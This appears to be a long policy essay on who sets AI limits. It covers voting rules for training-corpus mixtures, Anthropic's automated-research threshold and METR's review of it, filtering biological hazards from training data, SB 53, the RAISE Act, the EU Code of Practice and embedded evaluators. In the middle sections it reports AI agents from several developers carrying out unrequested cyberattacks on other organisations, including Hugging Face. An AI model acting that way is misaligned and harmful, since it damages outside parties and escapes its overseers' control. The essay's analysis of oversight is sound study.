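The median gives each source the share that the middle person wants. Here the middle person always belongs to the majority, so the majority gets exactly what it wants. The argument for this is that it leaves people, on average, closest to what they asked for. But medians don't always add up to 100 per cent. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) gives the example of three people who want to divide a budget among three projects as 50/50/0, 50/0/50 and 0/50/50. The median for each project is 50, so the shares total 150 per cent and have to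 be scaled down.

The last rule makes the largest distance as small as possible, on the view that no group should end up much worse off than the others. The result does not depend on group size, so source C would still get 37 per cent of the corpus if the smallest group were one person with the same wish.

*Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) compares eight rules on ten properties and makes a strong case for the average. With three or more sources, it is the only rule that treats voters alike, gives a source any share that all voters request for it, and sets each source's share using only the requests for that source. It is also easy to explain. Its main weakness is that voters can gain by lying about the shares they want.

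### The reward for exaggerating

If the smallest group claims to want 0/0/100, the average becomes 66/24/10, and its distance from the split the group really wants falls from 144 to 140. The majority could gain more by claiming 100/0/0, which would cut its own distance from 44 to 32 if everyone else were honest.

If each group asks only for the source it thinks gets too little, the result is 60/30/10. The majority's distance is then 60, which is worse than if every group had told the truth, but no group can do better by being the only one to return to honesty. The rule that protects the worst-off group is even easier to exploit. The same false claim of 0/0/100 would change that rule's result to 40/10/50 and cut the smallest group's distance from 87 to 60.

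Puppe and Rollmann tested whether people really vote this way. They put 120 participants into groups of five to divide 100 units of money among three projects, and paid them more when the result was closer to an ideal they had been assigned. When the average vote set the division, participants mostly voted for extremes if the best dishonest vote was easy to work out, and none of the 288 results matched what honest voting would have produced. Using a median scaled to fit the budget raised that to only 39 of 288, but it left participants better off overall.

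Elkind and colleagues argue that lying matters less when people cannot predict how others will vote, as in a large conference. This argument probably applies less to a corpus, because speakers of a minority language can predict even without a poll that the average will give their language less than they want.

### Rules that make honesty the best policy

*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) introduces a rule called independent markets, under which no voter can gain by lying.

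1. Add imaginary voters, one more than the number of real ones. At first they all ask for nothing.
2. For each source, line up the real and imaginary requests and take the middle one.
3. Raise the imaginary requests, keeping them evenly spaced from zero upwards, until the middle requests for all the sources add up to 100 per cent.

Someone who already requests a larger share for a source than it receives cannot raise that share by requesting even more, because the middle request does not change. A lie can move the imaginary requests, but Freeman and colleagues prove that the liar never gains more from this than they lose from the lie itself.

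If the population is treated as ten voters, the rule gives a 60/30/10 split, which stays the same even if the smallest group claims to want 0/0/100. Averaging gives the same split when every group exaggerates. An honest group therefore no longer loses out to a dishonest one, but the majority does worse than it would if everyone answered honestly and the answers were averaged.

The rule can also produce a split that a public body would find hard to defend. If one voter wants 80/20/0 and another wants 80/0/20, the rule gives 60/20/20, even though both wanted 80 per cent for the first source and both would prefer 80/10/10.

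Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, present a newer rule, UtilProp, that raises the imaginary requests one at a time. It gives 80/10/10 in the two-voter case and 60/30/10 for the corpus. It is proportional, meaning that if each voter wants the whole budget to go to one source, each source's share of the budget equals its share of supporters. Cembrano and colleagues prove that no other known truthful and proportional rule ever satisfies voters more in total.

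Protecting minorities still lowers the overall match between the result and people's ideal mixtures. In the corpus example, the result matches 77 per cent of the average person's ideal mixture under the median and 66 per cent under UtilProp. With m sources, the best possible total match can be up to (√m + 1)/2 times what UtilProp achieves, and no proportional rule has a better guarantee. That is about 1.4 times with three sources and 5.5 times with 100, so proportionality could lower the match much more when there are many small sources.

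Mathematicians have also proved that some of these problems have no complete solution. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024) show in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* that if people judge a result by its total distance from the division they want, no rule can be truthful, proportional and efficient (nobody could gain without someone else losing) at once. de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found truthful rules of a different kind in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, but the known limits on fairness apply to them too.

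Under a stronger standard of fairness, every voter gets an equal share of the budget and can spend it only on sources that end up with no more than that voter wanted. The 60/30/10 corpus meets this standard, because each group can spend its share on the source that falls furthest short of what it wanted. But Cembrano and colleagues prove that no rule that treats the sources alike can always meet the standard and also prevent voters from gaining by misreporting what they want. In their example, one voter wants 50/50/0 and another wants equal thirds, so the result has to be equal thirds. The first voter can gain by claiming to want about 42/29/29, because the result then matches her claim, which is closer to what she really wants than equal thirds.

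### Do people think in distances?

These proofs assume that people care about total distance, which can be an odd way to measure satisfaction. Brandt and colleagues imagine someone who wants to divide conference time among three countries in shares of 10/40/50. By total distance, 0/45/55 is a good result, even though one country gets no time. Similarly, someone who wanted a tenth of the corpus to be in Welsh would presumably object to getting none.

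Brandt and colleagues therefore propose measuring a person's satisfaction by the source that falls furthest short, proportionally, of what they wanted. If someone wants 40/60/0 and gets 60/30/10, source B has half the share they wanted, so their satisfaction is 50 per cent. Under this measure, truthfulness, efficiency and fairness are compatible. The rule that achieves all three picks the mixture with the highest product of everyone's satisfaction, and even groups cannot benefit by coordinating their lies. For the example corpus, it also gives 60/30/10.

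People's preferences do not seem to fit either measure. For *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) ran 82 polls in Israel in which participants gave their ideal public budget and then chose between pairs of imperfect ones. Neither measure consistently predicted most people's choices. Fewer than 10 per cent consistently treated an increase as equal to a cut of the same size and every budget item as equally important, as total distance requires. Almost 90 per cent consistently preferred budgets that lay further along a straight line towards their ideal, but that assumption is too weak to support the proofs that the rules are truthful. A voter with ordinary tastes might therefore still gain by lying under a "truthful" rule, though probably in ways harder to spot than asking for 100 per cent.

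### Who draws up the lists

Somebody has to decide what counts as a source before anyone votes. Suppose an official splits general web pages into two equal categories, such as news and blogs, and every group wants equal amounts of each. Under independent markets, the web's total share rises from 60 to 75 per cent, while books fall to 19 per cent and the minority language to 6, even though nobody's wishes have changed. Another advantage of the average is that it would stay at 68 per cent web, 24 per cent books and 8 per cent minority language. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar weakness in post-training, where adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others.

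The division also depends on which groups are listed. If each of the three groups had an equal voice regardless of size, the average would be 50/23/27, and the minority language would get more than three times as much. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, names seven groups in advance, including regulators, industry representatives, academic researchers and affected communities. It counts all affected communities together as one group, the same as industry.

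Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide how much weight each group gets, but they do not say who the groups should be. The council would have to choose its own members and voting rule, which raises the same problem of how to divide influence. Still, people may find it easier to agree on weights before they know which corpus those weights will produce.

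### Changing minds, and changing models

The voting rules treat people's wishes as fixed, but people may change their minds when they hear from one another. If speakers of the minority language persuaded the majority to accept 80/10/10 instead of 90/10/0, the average would become 62/24/14, adding six percentage points to their language's share, compared with two from exaggerating. Bachmann and colleagues accept that some decisions need deliberation before the vote. A group that has publicly explained what it wants may also find it harder to submit a false request.

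The largest gap is that people presumably care about the model's answers rather than the corpus, and no known formula converts a source's share of the corpus into the quality of those answers. The first few per cent of text in a language may matter far more than the next few, but total distance counts a rise from 0 to 5 per cent the same as one from 80 to 85. Halpern and colleagues make the related point that in post-training, a fair way of combining ratings does not guarantee a model that treats people fairly.

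Some winning mixtures may also be impossible to build. In a corpus the size of Apertus's, an 8 per cent share would be 1.2 trillion tokens, about eight times as many as all the languages outside its top 40 had combined. The developer would have to repeat the same text many times, probably with diminishing returns. It would make more sense to train trial models on several feasible mixtures and ask people to compare their answers, although each trial model would have to be large enough to hold a conversation.

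## Who sets capability limits today, and what do outsiders contribute?

Frontier developers still choose their own thresholds, but lawmakers have started to require them to set thresholds, and a few outside organisations check whether a model has crossed them. A panel could set an acceptable level of risk by taking the median of its members' answers, but no frontier developer is known to have let a panel do this.

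### From a danger to a response

A developer's safety framework specifies a danger, a test for it, a capability threshold and a required response. One example is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company applied in a risk report in August 2026.

The danger is that AI will do so much of the work of improving AI that people can no longer understand or control the results. No test can measure this directly, so Anthropic estimates how much AI has sped up its research, using indicators such as benchmark scores. In August, the early warning threshold was a factor of 2, meaning two years' progress at the old rate in one year. A developer that reaches an early warning threshold usually strengthens its safeguards and justifies carrying on before the full danger arrives. Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, so the threshold did not oblige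 it to do anything more.

Anthropic's staff made that judgement, and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, then reviewed it with access to a private version of the report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed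 the threshold.

METR also made its own estimate of Anthropic's progress up to October. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark calculation gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

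A threshold of 2 falls well inside that interval. Anthropic would have had to respond if it was required to act whenever it could not rule out a factor of 2, but not if it was required to act only once it was confident of having passed 2. Better measurement would narrow the range, but somebody would still have to decide whether a false alarm is worse than a missed warning. The baseline also matters, because a company that always compared its progress with the previous year's could speed up by half every year and never reach a factor of 2.

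### Limits made by leaving text out

Developers can also limit a model's capabilities before training begins, by removing dangerous text from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The team included researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit group, and the British government's AI Security Institute, so outsiders helped to develop this kind of limit. They used software to search documents for terms common in writing about biological threats, then used a classifier to select which of the suspicious documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

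The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models scored much lower on tests of dangerous biology and about the same as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added in post-training. This resistance is especially useful for models that anyone can download and retrain.

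However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, such as results from a search tool. This weakens the limit, but it also means a vaccine researcher could supply the missing papers herself.

How much such users lose depends on how many harmless documents the filter removes. Suppose that 100,000 of a corpus's one billion documents are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of them but also removes 1 per cent of the rest. It deletes 95,000 dangerous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones would probably concern medicine or microbiology, because those most resemble the dangerous text. A general test might not show the loss, much as Fan and colleagues' general averages barely changed when medical publishers withdrew their pages.

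More precise filters remove less useful knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing only the medical tokens from each document did less damage to other knowledge than removing whole documents. In their largest models, it reduced medical ability as much as training with 1/7,000 of the computing power would have. But the filtered model was still bad at medicine for every user. A developer can relax a finished chatbot's content filter for a hospital it has vetted, but it has to train the model further to restore knowledge that was never in the corpus.

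OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the models it released for download in 2025. People can read and dispute a published threshold but not a private filter, even though the filter may affect more of what they can use a model for.

### The rules in December 2026

Four sets of rules apply, or will soon apply, to the leading developers. Legislators decided what the first three require, but even under those, the developer chooses the capability threshold.

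| Rules | Who wrote them | Who sets the threshold | Who can act against the developer | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State legislators, drawing on an expert report | The developer | The state's attorney general | Publishing a safety framework and following it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State legislators, with changes agreed with the governor | The developer | The state's attorney general | Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
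| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | EU legislators wrote the Act, and independent experts drafted the Code | The developer | The European Commission | The Act, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Code is voluntary |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The White House issued it and six companies signed | The developer | Nobody, under the accord itself | Nothing legally |

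California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Each large developer decides which capabilities could lead to one. Once a company has published its framework, breaking it is illegal, so promises that had been voluntary are now duties. But the company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Members of the public can report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law gives them no way to challenge a threshold they consider too high.

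Academics had more influence on SB 53 than on most of these rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. The group's report favoured transparency and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 included both.

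The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that both states already require published safety frameworks, although New York's requirements do not take effect until 1 January 2027. Anthropic wants a federal law that would also require regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

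The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, evaluate their models, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk. A developer can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and explain them to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can challenge those criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

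### Who drafted the European Code

Thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, chaired the groups that drafted the Code. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version appeared that July.

The list of risks that every signatory must assess shrank from six in the first draft to four in the final Code. The final Code kept cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and manipulation, but not automated AI research or large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a list of risks for developers to consider. Automated research also stopped being listed separately, a year before it became the subject of METR's dispute with Anthropic. The final Code requires independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but a developer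 can avoid it by showing that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or by failing to find a qualified evaluator.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that access to the drafters had been unequal. Developers had attended special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to submit questions online and get enough votes for them. The AI Act itself treats the two sides differently, letting the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process".

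Almost 1,000 people took part, but most were only consulted. Separate meetings were defensible on practical grounds, because only developers could explain how a rule would affect their training runs. However, a charity concerned about discrimination needed to hear the companies' arguments in order to answer them. The workshops are not proof that companies shortened the list, since EU law already prohibits much discrimination.

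### An accord without a threshold

The White House accord is much thinner. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train or deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
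2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

These layers are a reasonable way to check a limit, but companies can sign up to all four without saying which abilities are too dangerous. The accord's terms fill a single page. Trump called them "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord leaves room for later legislation.

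The federal government also tests some models before release, if their developers agree. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a framework that officials reviewed with four companies in August. Developers can submit advanced models up to 30 days before release, but the threshold for which models count as advanced is classified. Secrecy may be justified if publishing the threshold would reveal what officials fear most, but it also prevents outsiders from arguing that the threshold is wrong.

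### Amodei's plan to slow down

Some of the most detailed proposals for outside control have come from Amodei, who heads a company that would be subject to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on the company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

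He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside testers, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access to its models and training processes. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek whatever agreements with authoritarian governments they could verify.

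In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added an outline for American legislation. It has five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
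2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, and even training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** The law would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making developers wait before using a much stronger model to build its successors.
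5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle develops Amodei's call in June for mandatory testing and for the government to be able to stop dangerous models, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. The fifth principle is the vaguest. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of capability. Under that definition, pacing the industry requires first choosing a capability threshold for the whole industry.

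Anthropic has done some of this on its own. It began working with embedded evaluators in the autumn. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving later ones, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company's published limit apparently did not require it either, so the delay was its leaders' decision.

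There has been less progress outside Anthropic. The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but did not agree on any limit to the pace of AI development. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which is much less than a joint limit. No legislation has put the five principles into effect.

Critics of a slowdown worry that it would let Chinese developers catch up. To prevent this, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports, remote access to data centres, and the copying of American models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, suspects that Anthropic has a commercial motive. It was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it wanted the government to require other companies to do the kind of testing it already did. A company can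 benefit from a good rule, so this does not show that the proposals are wrong, but it is a reason for somebody else to draft the legislation.

### Inside, but independent?

Embedded evaluators are the most developed part of the plan. Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is far more access than academic researchers normally get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

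Karpf doubts that such people can stay independent. He argues that if Anthropic pays them what its own staff earn, they depend on it, and if they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

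METR avoids the most direct form of this problem because it took no payment for the assessment. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can presumably pay competitive salaries for some posts, but its staff could still move to Anthropic later. A waiting period before such moves would help, though it might make good evaluators harder to recruit.

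In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) is more worried about friendships. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but the criteria would not necessarily exclude an evaluator whose best friend runs the team being evaluated. The field is small, so a strict rule on friendships might exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

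SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff. METR's work at Anthropic from August to October took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and found enough to question Anthropic's conclusion about its own threshold. A small team can therefore be useful, but this one could not have watched every training run.

Evaluators face constraints besides size. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, points out that they need expertise suited to the system and methods that others can repeat. They may also need to test the software around a model, because better software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

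METR also does not fully control what it publishes. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September Amodei promised evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto a finding, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides which material falls into those categories.

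The first large assessment under that arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to train models would defeat the purpose of a plan to slow down, but the redactions also serve Anthropic's interest in keeping that information from competitors.

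METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence they cannot see, which makes its independence more important. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could check that judgement without making the evidence public.

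The most serious weakness is that Anthropic can end the evaluators' access. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors work there because the government requires it, and that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without legal force. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if nobody threatens to end the access.

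Amodei partly agrees. In his November essay, he warns against relying on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because one company that defects could endanger everyone. His third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would answer Karpf's main objection. For now, METR's published criticism is evidence that it can disagree with its host, but one report cannot show what would happen if an evaluator concluded that the company should stop.

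### Checking a limit is not choosing it

METR checks Anthropic against a threshold that Anthropic chose. Even if METR's staff were perfectly independent, they could establish only whether the company had kept to that threshold. They could not decide that a factor of 2 was too fast for everybody else.

Outside evaluators who only check a company's limits can still influence them. METR's review showed how much depended on the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two", and Anthropic could respond by defining the threshold more precisely. Evaluators can also point out that a company has no test for a danger it claims to limit. These contributions are technical, and they don't give METR's staff a better claim than Anthropic's staff to decide how much risk is acceptable.

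A government agency would have a better claim to set capability limits, but it may also be limited to checking models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staffing allows. Because CAISI would have about five frontier developers to cover, the institute thinks government assessments could be faster than building up a market of private assessors.

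Amodei's second principle would give the government a real share in the choice, because officials who can block a model for posing an "unacceptable risk" have to decide what is acceptable. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That process could let outsiders see the proposed threshold, submit evidence and appeal, though he has not said who should have those rights. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for democratic processes to make such choices, and argues that the federal government is well placed to help because it has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match.

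The Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with the Democrats. If Cohen is right and Congress cannot override the veto, American developers could keep choosing their own thresholds until at least January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

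## What limits do citizens choose, and could an assembly set them?

Pollsters seldom ask people where a capability threshold should lie, but during 2026 they repeatedly asked Americans how fast AI should develop. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls. The share who said that AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, ranged from 55 to 77 per cent.

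| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What the question was about | Too fast, slow down or stop | About right | Too slow or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" is moving too quickly | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% | 37% | 7% |
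| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should slow or stop "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | 14% | 5% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast" | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% | 21% | 1% |

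The margins of error range from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 22-point gap between CBS and Quinnipiac, and opinion probably did not move that far in a week. The wording is a better explanation. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and offered a slowdown or a stop until somebody could evaluate their safety, which implies that nobody has done so yet and makes stopping sound temporary. In that poll 30 per cent wanted companies to stop, compared with 12 per cent in the CBS poll, which gave no reason for stopping and no end date.

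Fox asked about the use of AI, so someone tired of their bank's chatbot could answer "too quickly" without having any view on what developers should build. Fox also ran its poll in January, before the incidents in which AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. The two polls' questions differ too much to treat the rise from 59 per cent in January to 71 per cent in October as a trend, or as a reaction to those incidents.

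Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls that published figures by party, by 10 to 27 points. In three of the four, most Republicans said AI was moving too fast. The fourth, by CBS, was the only one that asked what companies should do, and 41 per cent of Republicans wanted them to slow down or stop. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose an American slowdown because they expect China to carry on. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that models will act on their own to harm people, although there is also optimism about scientific advances.

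The AP-NORC poll, which used a panel recruited by random sampling, also asked what the government's priorities should be. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. But when asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent trusted neither, while 23 per cent chose the Democrats and 21 per cent chose the Republicans.

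*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a sixth poll, in which half of 1,502 registered voters thought AI was moving too fast, the lowest share of the six. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and whom the AI industry later targeted when he ran for Congress. Bores had a reason to want a high figure, so the low result counts in the pollster's favour. Voters in both parties also agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, though few people would disagree with a question worded that way.

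The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. Many of these opinions may therefore be weakly held, and some may be made up on the spot and change the next time the question is asked, like those Ghafouri and colleagues found in preference data.

All six polls are American, and Americans are unusually anxious about AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in 2025, 88 per cent of respondents said it was important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. That question is closer to a capability limit than the American ones about pace, because it concerns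 the power to stop a particular product, but it does not define serious harm.

### Why a view on pace is not a threshold

Setting a capability threshold requires naming a danger, choosing a way to measure it, picking a level, and saying what the developer must do on reaching it. A survey respondent who says AI development is "too fast" has done none of this. Suppose an accountant who fears for her job and a doctor who fears an engineered virus both give that answer. The accountant might be content if companies delayed office software by five years, while the doctor might want one narrow ability withheld permanently and everything else released now. A third respondent who thinks the pace is about right could agree with the doctor about the virus.

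Slowing down also doesn't settle where to stop. If models would reach a dangerous level of ability in three years at the present rate, they would reach it in six at half that rate. The extra three years help only if people use them, for example to build defences or agree on a limit.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research does concern pace, since it applies when AI has doubled the speed of the company's research. Even here the polls are little help. The 64 per cent who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast may think a 1.5-fold speed-up is already too much, or may never have considered the question. Quinnipiac's question comes nearest to a rule, because it makes further development depend on a safety evaluation, but it doesn't specify the result a model would need. Introducing an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, in *Citizens’ Assemblies in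 AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) writes that polls give only broad indicators of how the public may judge different proposals.

If a pollster asked people directly for the highest yearly risk of disaster they would accept, the answers would be hard to trust. If a disaster would kill a million people, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 means 100 expected deaths a year, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 means 10. Few people can grasp that difference during a ten-minute survey, and they would also need to know what benefits the risk would bring.

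### What people say when they have more time

*Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence as the country's first national public assembly on AI governance. The organisers chose 40 people at random from the adult population, and the members came from 21 states and from across the political spectrum. Over eight days, they met by video and heard eight computer scientists and AI ethicists explain how AI systems work, how governments regulate them, and what developers build from search histories, health records, pictures of faces and administrative data.

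More members blamed harm on developers and the organisations that deploy AI than on individual users, though they held users responsible for misuse. Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who was accountable. They also agreed, without prompting, that an AI system does serious harm if it violates somebody's rights, even when it is "technically correct". That judgment starts to define a limit by identifying what kind of harm should count. But the cases they studied were particular uses of AI, such as face recognition, and Zhang does not report that they set a level of ability at which a developer should stop.

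By the end, nearly all the members felt informed enough to tell someone what AI is and does. This is encouraging, but the test is not demanding and relies on the members' own judgement of what they had learned. Zhang gives no figures for how far their opinions changed. Forty people is also a small sample. If such a group split 24 to 16, the sampling error would be about 15 points either way, so a majority of the whole country might have taken the opposite view after the same eight days. When the vote is close, an assembly's reasons may be more useful than its vote.

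The members' conclusions were not binding. Zhang wanted federal agencies to try assemblies in their rule-making. Zhang also wanted public research funders to pay for the assemblies, so that the organisers would not depend on companies.

The Collective Intelligence Project tried a quicker method with OpenAI in June 2023, a few months before its better-known work with Anthropic. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how 1,000 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, said what mattered most to them in making AI safe for the public. A website showed them two statements at a time, and they picked the more important one. They could also add their own statements. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants.

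The five highest-ranked statements all came from participants. The first was that people should fully understand what AI models are and how they work, because relying too heavily on something they did not understand was "a huge concern". The second was that there should be sufficient regulation. The lowest-ranked statement called for getting rid of regulations and letting AI run wild. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, and the three highest were about oversight, understanding and governance, ahead of every specific danger. Misuse came fourth, and the category that included AI systems "taking over" came sixth.

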